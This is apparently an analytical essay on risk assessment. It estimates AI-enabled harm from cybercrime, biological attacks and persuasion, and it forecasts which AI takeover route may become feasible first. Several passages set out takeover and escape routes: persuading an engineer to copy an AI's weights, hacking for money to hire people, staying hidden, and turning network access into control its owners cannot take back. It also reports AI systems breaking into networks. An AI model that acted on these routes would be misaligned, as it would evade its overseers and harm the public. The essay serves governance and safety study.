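AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose 100 criminals each try a certain fraud 10 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $5 million a year. Now suppose AI attracts 25 more criminals, lets all 125 make 12 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 12%. The expected harm becomes 1,500 × 0.12 × $50,000, or $9 million a year, so AI has added $4 million a year.

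Subtracting the starting risk avoids a problem with uplift ratios, which can be the same whether that risk is large or tiny. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The hard part is getting from a test score to the numbers in the formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for doing this:

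1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of completing each step and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
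6. Combine the answers in a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the total harm.

In the fraud example, the first three steps produce the $5 million figure, and the next two produce the figures for extra criminals (25), extra attempts and the success rate (12%). The last step would replace the single figure of $9 million with a range.

Murray works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made the estimates for one kind of attack, and the team experimented with using language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm.

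The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Still, the largest uncertainties were in the parts of the formula that a test of hacking ability doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

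### What AI hacking might add to cybercrime

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the formula to look for danger thresholds that could apply to every AI company. For hacking, they started with other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on worldwide security spending. It counts the cost of defence as harm but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

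Anterola and colleagues then estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. The table groups their ten types of attack into seven.

| Type of attack | Harm without AI, per year | Extra attempts because of AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Added harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
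| Simple malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against larger firms | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-protected organisations or through suppliers | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.2 billion |
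| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole nations | $30 billion | 2% | 0.1% to 0.2% | $0.01 billion |

The first row uses an assumed baseline of 80 million criminal attempts a year without AI and an assumed cost of $10,000 per success. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed. That makes 1.92 million more victims and $19.2 billion more harm.

Anterola and colleagues assumed nearly all of these inputs. They chose the figures for harm without AI so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion, and they cite no measurements for the extra attempts. Changing only this baseline total from $100 billion to $1 trillion raises the added harm from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. They didn't calculate a range that includes the uncertainty in the other inputs.

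The calculation also counts only extra attacks. If AI helped existing phishers too, raising their success rate from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

The only number that comes directly from a hacking test is the 60% for larger firms, which is Mythos Preview's success rate on "The Last Ones". If the model had never finished that range, the total would still be $49.9 billion, so almost three-quarters of the estimated harm doesn't depend on the hacking score. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate for larger firms by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge that the two estimates differ about sevenfold. The lower estimate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

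Anterola and colleagues call $67.9 billion an upper bound because they left out any help that AI gives to defenders. This omission matters most for phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the first four rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. But they also warn that AI attacking by itself could make far more attempts than they assumed, so the true figure could be higher than $67.9 billion.

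The estimate depends heavily on who can use the model. If the weights are downloadable, the added harm doubles to $135.8 billion. If only vetted customers have access, it falls to $0.32 billion, although the researchers' figures for the effect of vetting are guesses too. Because the same ability can produce such different amounts of expected harm, the estimate is more useful to a company deciding how to release a model than for ranking abilities.

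In the end, Anterola and colleagues didn't base their proposed hacking threshold on dollars. They would require extra safeguards once a model reliably shows that it can complete the whole range at least some of the time, and they say they would keep this rule even if their harm estimates changed.

### Why biology has no threshold

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divided an attack into six stages, starting with planning and ending with avoiding detection. The chance of a completed attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. They couldn't estimate these chances with any confidence.

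Every term of the formula is hard to estimate because there have been so few attacks. The number of attempts a year is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

Anterola and colleagues also looked for a test that covers the whole attack, that other groups have validated and that models haven't already mastered, but they found none. The virology questions cover only part of the process, and outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's uplift trials.

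Even the structure of the calculation is open to dispute. A physical bottleneck keeps the product low, but an attacker may have several ways past it. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³), so an estimate based on a single route would be too low.

The team did describe the threshold it would set if it had the evidence. Safeguards would apply once experts estimated that AI had multiplied the chance of a completed attack by an agreed factor, such as two, and that the gain was mostly in the stages that now hold attackers back. This threshold is a ratio, so it would bring back the problem with ratios.

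The third ability they studied was automated AI research, and they gave up on expected harm for it because faster research could lead to harm in so many ways. They instead proposed a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for three months. The speedup for Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times. Expected harm therefore produced a figure for only one of the three abilities, and persuasion wasn't one of the three.

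### Putting a price on deaths

Cybercrime mostly causes financial losses and a biological attack would mostly kill people, so comparing the two requires an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses separate thresholds instead. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

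If lawmakers meant the two triggers to be equally serious, and we ignore injuries, each death would be worth $20 million. But the law doesn't require that reading, and lawmakers may have just chosen round numbers for harms that seemed bad enough.

Anterola and colleagues compare their hacking estimate with the $1 billion trigger, but they note that the trigger applies to one incident, while their estimate covers a year of crime. At $10,000 per victim, it would take 100,000 successful phishing attacks to cause $1 billion in damage, and those attacks would normally be separate incidents. The added harm could therefore be 68 times the trigger without any single incident qualifying as a catastrophe under the law.

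For biological attacks, they would count casualties and compare them with the trigger of 50 deaths, which avoids a debatable conversion into dollars. They note that deaths can still be converted using the value of a statistical life, which government economists use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use figures somewhat above this.

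If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. The $67.9 billion of added cybercrime would then be as bad as a 0.68 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. At $1 million per death, the equivalent increase would be 6.8 points. Whether hacking or biology looks more dangerous could therefore depend on the value assigned to a death, even if everyone agreed about the probabilities.

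The dollar value of a death is hard to settle with evidence. One method bases it on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. People in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so the method gives their lives a lower value, which matters for a pandemic that could kill people everywhere. Using one value for the whole world avoids that result, but the figure then no longer reflects what the people at risk would pay. The method also measures how people respond to small risks. Multiplying the result by a million treats a pandemic as a million separate accidents and leaves out what happens to a society when so many people die together.

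Many regulators distinguish between one large accident and many small ones, a distinction that a single expected value loses. Koessler and colleagues describe graphs that keep it by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen. But in one survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Regulators with decades of experience differ by a factor of 100,000, so AI companies are unlikely to agree on a limit soon.

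### What persuasion would need

Applying the formula to persuasion requires identifying a harm that results when the persuasion succeeds. A 13-point shift in people's agreement with a policy does not obviously translate into deaths or dollars, and it may do no harm. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators and companies still need suitable measures of disinformation and disruption to society.

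Expected deaths from persuasion would be easier to estimate if the persuasion led to an action with a known risk. Suppose a chatbot argues against a vaccine in conversations with 10 million people, 1% of them refuse it as a result, and each refusal adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected harm is 100 deaths. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate each of them. They would have to count actual refusals, because an attitude shift that mostly fades within months doesn't show what people will do.

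*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available estimate of what political persuasion costs. Its two experiments, with 10,417 people, compared chatbots with persuasive videos, including real campaign advertisements. One experiment tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points whether people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a teacher's three-minute video. On a five-point scale covering three related policies, a little over half of the effect of both the chatbot and the video remained after five weeks.

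Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. At those costs, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 people with chatbots, if enough people were willing to talk to one, and 10,000 without them. Chen and colleagues say that ordinary campaigning is still much easier to expand. The models they tested are now old, and stronger ones may persuade more of the people who talk to them.

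Cost per persuaded voter helps with the first two terms of the formula because it gives the number of successes a budget can buy, but it doesn't measure harm per success. Chen and colleagues tested arguments for immigrants' tuition and transgender rights and against a higher minimum wage. Whether an extra supporter of any of these positions counts as a harm or a benefit depends on one's politics, so researchers would have to take sides to put a dollar figure on the harm.

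Estimating expected deaths and dollars would also require a rule for deciding what caused a harm. Koessler and colleagues mention the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Suppose a candidate wins by 5,000 votes after a chatbot gains the candidate 6,000 votes, advertisements gain 7,000 and bad weather keeps 8,000 of the opponent's voters at home. The candidate would have lost if any one of these had been missing, so the test makes each of them a cause of the whole result. Adding up the harm from each would count the same election three times.

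Murray and colleagues believe their method could cover harmful manipulation because, like hacking, it involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. So far they have tested the method in depth only on hacking. They make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up through a chain of effects over time, and the harms of much political persuasion seem to be of this kind.

Fraud fits the method much better, but researchers usually count it as cybercrime. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. Their example is phishing, and it covers more convincing messages, better targeting and the use of AI to block attacks. Phishing works by deceiving people into clicking a link or giving away a password, so their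 model is partly a model of persuasion.

The dollar totals depend heavily on how crimes are classified. Phishing and business email fraud account for $34.2 billion of the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to hacking. If we counted both as persuasion, persuasion would add $34.2 billion a year and hacking $33.7 billion, reversing their order. Many of these crimes combine deception with technical skill, so neither classification is clearly right.

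### What the incident records can support

Hacking has by far the best records of the three. According to Anterola and colleagues, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Investigators can often count the victims of such crimes and trace the payments.

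Even here, the reported losses are only about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate, because many victims never report the crime and the reported figure covers only complaints to one country's police. AI's share of any increase is also hard to measure, since criminals and defenders are both adopting new models.

The record of biological attacks sets only a very high upper limit on expected harm. If 50 years pass without an attack that kills a million people, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly probability was below about 6%. At $10 million per death, the expected harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $600 billion a year, and the upper figure is more than the estimate for all cybercrime. The calculation also assumes that the probability stayed constant, which is doubtful if AI is making attacks easier.

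Persuasion provides plenty of events to study, but cause and effect are hard to establish. Investigators can find a network of fake accounts and count its posts, but they can't observe how an election would have gone without it. Fraud is again the exception, because victims know how much money they lost and often whom they sent it to.

### High expected harm without takeover

Suppose AI enables 10,000 frauds a year that cost $1 million each. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster has the same expected harm, but only the disaster might bring an AI closer to power.

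The hacking estimate is mostly of the first kind, since about 73% of the added harm comes from high-volume crime that needs little skill. The attacks most relevant to a takeover are probably those on well-protected organisations, critical infrastructure and whole nations, and together they contribute only $0.25 billion. If AI made ten times as many of these attacks succeed, the total would rise from $67.9 billion to about $70 billion, an increase too small to detect given the uncertainty in the baseline.

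Anterola and colleagues chose low success rates for these attacks because they assumed that a model like Mythos Preview would give little help to operations on the scale of a national intelligence agency. They made that assumption before GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the "Zero Energy" network in every run. But raising the success rates wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the total mixes theft from individuals with attacks that could give an AI lasting control.

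Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events account for much of the total harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately. They also note that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so there are no past attempts from which to estimate a misaligned system's chances of success.

Low expected harm doesn't guarantee safety either. An AI that persuaded an engineer to copy its weights to an outside computer might cause no deaths or financial losses until much later, so the incident would rank below an ordinary week of credit card fraud on a scale of yearly damage.

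Counting the takeover itself as a harm, with a very large value in deaths or dollars, would help little. The expected harm of each route would then depend mainly on the probability that it leads to takeover, which is what we wanted the scale to help us estimate. Anyone who already had that probability for each route could compare the routes without converting anything into deaths or dollars.

### Whether the numbers can be corrected

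Defenders of expected harm accept that their early figures are rough, but argue mainly that people can find and fix mistakes in explicit numbers much more easily than in words such as "severe". Murray and colleagues hope that publishing estimates will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but losses barely change, researchers know to revise it.

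There is some evidence for this. Murray and colleagues gave a security expert 12 probabilities to review after secretly changing three of them and the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This was one person reviewing one scenario, but it suggests hacking experts know enough to reject a bad estimate. The sevenfold gap between the two success rates for larger firms is another example, since readers can see it only because Anterola and colleagues published both calculations.

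A risk analysis can be useful even when people have good reasons to distrust its totals. In 1975, American nuclear regulators published a study that estimated the probability of serious reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulators later withdrew part of their support. But the study also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators most, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island started with minor faults.

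Correcting individual inputs won't fix a formula that omits something important. Multiplying fixed estimates, for example, leaves out the extra criminals who will attempt an attack once it becomes profitable, and the extra money companies will spend on defence as their losses grow. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies may prefer the assumptions that make their own products look safe. They argue that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

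AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, recommends using numbers for risks that researchers can model, and structured scenarios for risks where the error bars would be unacceptably large (AIGI, 2025). On the present evidence, researchers can put numbers on cybercrime and fraud but need scenarios for biological attacks and political persuasion.

Takeover belongs there too, and we can't wait for several takeovers to check the estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses, as other industries do. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 might count as a near miss for hacking. Near misses in persuasion would be much harder to collect, since an engineer who almost did what an AI asked might never tell anyone.

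## Can anyone say which takeover route becomes feasible first?

Danger levels, rankings against experts, hours of work and expected deaths all fail to put the three abilities on one scale that also tracks how close an AI is to taking power. It may still be possible to say which takeover route will become feasible first, but that would require evidence that is mostly missing.

### The argument from incommensurability

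A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. To know which route will open first, we must know which ability is closest to its takeover threshold.
2. To know which ability is closest, we need a unit that measures all three.
3. There is no such unit.
4. So any claim about which route comes first is unfounded.

The third premise is close to true, at least for units that also measure nearness to takeover. The problem is that "closest" is ambiguous. If it means the smallest remaining gap in ability, the second premise is plausible, because we can't say whether 20 points of attitude shift is more or less than 200 hours of work. But then the first premise is false, since the route with the smaller gap can still become feasible later if that ability improves slowly. If "closest" means the shortest remaining time, the first premise is true but the second is false, because the time left before a threshold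 can be counted in months for every route, whatever unit measures the ability.

We can therefore say which route becomes feasible first if we have enough evidence about when each one will, even without a shared scale for measuring capabilities.

Forecasting even a single ability raises a problem that is harder to avoid. Predicting a date means extending a curve, but as Lewis argues, benchmarks are reliable only about the order of models. Suppose that models score 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years and the threshold is 160. The score reaches 160 in two more years if it doubles every year, but in three if the yearly gain keeps growing by 10 points. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, we can't use them to tell which curve is right.

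Lewis's objection makes dates less certain but not meaningless, because forecasters can still check whether a curve predicts how the next models perform. For hacking, the record is mixed. Growth in capability has looked roughly exponential, but AISI had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time within three months.

### What a date requires

To put a date on a route, a forecaster needs a growth curve for the ability, a takeover threshold on the same scale, and a link between test scores and success outside the test. If the ability keeps doubling at a steady rate, the calculation is

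months until threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

In METR's figures for mostly software-based work, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of public models at 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hacking route opens when an AI can complete work that takes a skilled person one working month, or 167 hours. That is 2.6 doublings away, so at that rate the route would open in about 9 months. If the threshold is instead one working year, or 2,000 hours, it is 6.2 doublings away and the route would open in about 22 months. Nobody has shown that either threshold is related to an AI's ability to take over.

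Suppose another route will open in 15 months. It opens second if the hacking threshold is a working month and first if the threshold is a working year. Uncertainty about this one threshold is therefore enough to leave the order unknown, even if we know everything else exactly.

We don't know all the other inputs exactly. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the calculation and gives the resulting number of months until the threshold.

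| Change | Threshold of 167 hours | Threshold of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 22 |
| Current horizon 2.3 times longer | 5 | 18 |
| Current horizon 2.3 times shorter | 14 | 27 |
| Doubling time of 5.7 months | 15 | 35 |
| Horizon 33 times shorter in real work | 28 | 41 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler, who calculated the possible error in horizons, and the 5.7-month doubling time for hacking comes from Lyptus Research. The last row uses the gap that Naam found between horizons estimated from benchmarks and those inside OpenAI, although that gap was for an 80% success rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. If this slower growth continues, even the last row is too early.

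By the same formula, an error in the threshold shifts the date more when the ability grows more slowly. If the true threshold is ten times our estimate, the date comes 12 months later when the ability doubles every 3.6 months, but 40 months later when it doubles once a year. If all three abilities sped up equally, the dates would be closer together, and governments would gain less from knowing which came first.

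A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. Lewis points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same could be true of takeover if an AI can try repeatedly without anyone noticing. If the first failure would get the AI shut down, even a 50% chance of success might be too low to justify an attempt.

How persuasive an AI would need to be to take over depends on who it has to persuade. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be unusually easy targets, because companies select leaders who expect AI to go well, and people tend to favour things they helped to create. If winning over one such person is enough, the threshold could be far lower than for winning over a country. But the post does not test how easily these executives change their minds, and their colleagues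 can object.

We can be more confident about which route becomes feasible first than about when either one does. Suppose our best guess is that hacking becomes feasible in 12 months, with a standard deviation of 6, and persuasion in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 12. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, hacking has an 81% chance of coming first. But both dates depend on how fast AI improves in general, so the errors are probably positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance rises to 93%.

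### Why persuasion and biology have no curve

A growth curve requires the same measurement on several generations of models. AISI can run each new model on an old cyber range, but researchers measuring lasting persuasion have to recruit thousands of people and then wait. The longest follow-up so far, by Hackenburg and colleagues, took five to ten months.

A single measurement can't show a trend, and this one is so imprecise that if a study of the same size found twice the lasting effect in a newer model, the difference might still be due to chance. The wait for results is also a problem. At METR's current rate, time horizons grow between 2.6 and 7 times in five to ten months, so newer models would have long overtaken the one tested by the time each result arrived.

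Linch thinks it is hard to know how persuasive AI is today, or even how persuasive it was three months ago, and that people understand AI's hacking and mathematical abilities much better. The studies in Linch's review seem to show AI becoming more persuasive, but they are hard to compare because they used different tasks, audiences and human competitors. In 2024, Claude 3 was about as persuasive as people, and a 2025 analysis of seven studies found no significant difference between AI and humans. By 2026, AI was beating champion debaters. Most of the earlier studies also measured what people said they believed, not what they did or still believed later.

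For biology, the largest trial of laboratory work covered only part of the process, used models from mid-2025 and has no published repeat with newer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters for their opinions on what repeats would show, and they expected a very slow rise. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the three central tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030, compared with 5.2% in the original trial.

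Nobody can safely test a full takeover route from start to finish, so a forecaster can plot progress only on a single stage, such as answering virology questions, and would have to guess how progress on the other stages relates to it.

### What the published claims say about order

Several well-known writings seem to say which route comes first. On a closer reading, most of them rank something else.

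In his 2023 prediction, Altman compared persuasion only with general intelligence and gave no date or threshold. AI's lead over champion debaters supports the prediction. But AI also took control of AISI's hardest network in 2026, so Altman could be right even if persuasion didn't come before hacking.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) comes closer, arguing that the balance between persuasion tools and people's defences could shift heavily towards the tools before other kinds of transformative AI arrive. One reason is that persuasion doesn't seem to require general intelligence. Another is that software can learn from millions of conversations, whereas older propagandists relied on slow and unreliable feedback. Yet Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

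The essay compares persuasion with transformative AI in general, so it doesn't rank persuasion against hacking. It also defines the date of a takeover unusually, as the point when it becomes too late to reduce the risk rather than the day an AI takes charge. By this definition, persuasion could matter first without being a takeover route. It might make a society worse at noticing and solving problems, which would leave that society vulnerable to an AI that takes over by hacking.

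Kokotajlo's point about feedback conflicts with a common reason for expecting hacking to come first. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both arguments could be right, because an AI can learn within minutes whether a person says they agree, but not whether they will still agree next year. Feedback may therefore be fast enough to train an AI to win an argument but too slow to train one to keep somebody's loyalty. How much this matters for takeover depends on whether an AI would need people's loyalty or only a single action from them, such as copying a file.

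Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests an order in which an AI might gain abilities, but doesn't rank the three routes. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on "cognitive superpowers", Bostrom lists six: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Weapons would come under technology research. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, a far higher standard than beating human experts. In the sample scenario, the AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and perhaps then develops any superpowers it still lacks. It prepares in secret before it acts openly. In that case, the gap between superhuman hacking and superhuman persuasion might be too short to matter.

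The summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the power that humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Test scores for hacking or persuasion can't resolve this dispute about the link between ability and success.

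*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, but it doesn't identify which takeover route would become feasible first. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers used for training could run hundreds of millions of copies for a year. These AIs would need a place where humans couldn't shut them down, and Karnofsky expects them to "mix-and-match" methods such as deceiving people, threatening them and hacking the companies that run them.

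In the essay, the AIs secure a base before they develop weapons there or fight openly. Karnofsky says that if people create only a few such AIs, the concern should be any AI that can find enough security holes to get free, copy itself and start recruiting. Hacking would then come first, but as part of a plan that later uses persuasion.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from May 2025 that The Sociable describes, asked whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things:

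- the goal of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

The attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer gives no dates, and takeover has different requirements, since an AI could rule over living people and rely on their work. But the list puts persuasion and weapons in the same plan. A plan that needs every item on a list becomes feasible only when the last one is available, so it matters little which came first.

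### Dates from experts

We can ask experts for dates instead of calculating them. An expert who says 2029 for one route and 2032 for another has put both on the same scale, after estimating the curve, the threshold and the link in their head.

The most developed example is in biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, how that chance would change if AI passed various tests, and when AI would pass them.

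In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. How dangerous an ability is can therefore depend heavily on what people do before it arrives.

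Most of the experts surveyed expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. That five-year error is larger than the gap between takeover routes in many arguments about which becomes feasible first.

In a later survey, the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three central tasks.

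| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The two groups of forecasters were different, but their errors suggest that no simple correction would work. Making every predicted date earlier would have improved the forecasts about the written test but worsened those about the laboratory.

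Expertise in virology didn't help either, since the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, did best, but the groups were small, so this ranking could partly be luck. The forecasters also disagreed widely about the danger itself, with the middle half of their estimates for the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents. These forecasts can't be used to date an AI seizing power with a biological weapon.

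Some predictions are hard to check even after their date has passed. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, one forecaster's timeline, predicted that by late 2025 AI would be able to support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. AI has helped novices far more on written tests than in the laboratory, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as support.

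For hacking, Murray and colleagues questioned experts using a four-step procedure meant to reduce the overconfidence common in expert estimates. But they asked how much a model of a given ability would change the risk, not when such a model would arrive. To produce a date, someone would have to combine the experts' answers with a growth curve for model ability.

It isn't clear who should give such answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. The participants saw promise in using language models to simulate experts, but existing tests of AI forecasting hadn't covered these technical questions.

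A panel on persuasion would face a more basic difficulty, because its members would first have to agree on which event they were trying to date. Experts who agreed about the facts could still give different dates for "AI becomes superhuman at persuasion", since some would say it has already happened. "AI persuades the head of a company to hand over control" is more specific.

Forecasts of AI progress in general can also change quickly. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that, before 2029, AI would be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

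The order of such dates may survive even a shift of a year or more in three months if AI research speeds up hacking and persuasion alike, because both dates would move. If a virologist forecasts 2030 for one milestone and a security researcher forecasts 2028 for another, the dates may differ only because the two forecasters disagree about AI progress in general. It might therefore work better to ask experts directly which milestone will come first, and by how long, than to collect separate dates from separate panels.

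### When the routes combine

The routes may not be separate, though the comparison so far treats them that way. An AI that breaks into a bank's computers can steal money and use it to hire people to do laboratory work. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 8* describes a similar chain, in which an AI gets money by hacking, then uses the money and no more than ordinary human persuasiveness to get AI researchers to help make it more intelligent.

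A plan that combines all three abilities could become feasible before any plan that relies on just one. Suppose each ability is enough by itself only at a very high level, but the combined plan needs only a moderate level of each. The table gives invented dates, in months from now.

| Ability | Moderate level | High enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 12 | 40 |
| Weapons | 20 | 60 |

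The combined plan becomes feasible in month 20, when the last of the moderate levels is reached. Hacking, the earliest single route, becomes feasible ten months later. Someone who predicted that hacking would come first would have ranked the separate routes correctly but still been surprised by the takeover.

If any one of the abilities is enough for a takeover, the takeover becomes feasible when the first ability arrives, but if the plan needs all of them, it becomes feasible only when the last one does. Many real plans would mix these two cases. For example, an AI could get its weights copied to an outside computer by stealing them or by persuading an engineer to copy them, so that step becomes feasible once it can do either. Building a laboratory would then take both money and people, so that step becomes feasible only once the AI can get both.

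So the question of which route comes first sometimes has no answer, because a plan that relies equally on hacking, payment and persuasion has no main means of gaining power. A gang that needs a safe-cracker, a driver and someone inside the bank has no main method either, though it knows which of the three it still has to find.

### Which step is holding each route back

A step in an AI's takeover plan is binding if improving it would raise the chance of success much more than improving any other step. Suppose a plan has three steps with success rates of 90%, 50% and 1%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The plan then succeeds 0.45% of the time. Perfecting the first step raises that to 0.5%, perfecting the second raises it to 0.9%, and perfecting the third raises it to 45%, so the third step is binding. We find the binding step by comparing probabilities within one plan, so we don't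 need to put persuasion and hacking on a common scale. Rough estimates may be enough when one step is far weaker than the rest.

The laboratory results suggest that physical work limits the weapons route. An AI acting alone can't use that route until it can get the work done by machines or by people it has paid, persuaded or threatened. If robots aren't good enough, the AI must first gain some influence over people. How much is unknown, and it could be far less than political persuasion requires, since a contract laboratory that doesn't know what it is making needs only a plausible order and a payment.

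For hacking, the "Zero Energy" results suggest that getting through a small network with no human defenders is no longer the main obstacle. Harder steps probably include staying hidden, which models did poorly at in Irregular's tests, and turning access into control that the owners can't take back. That last step hasn't been tested on any cyber range, so calling it a main obstacle is a judgement.

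The main obstacle to takeover by persuasion depends on the plan. A political campaign has to get people to talk to the AI and then keep them persuaded, and the evidence suggests that both are hard. An engineer who works with the model every day already talks to it, but we lack a measure of what it would take to get that engineer to break the rules.

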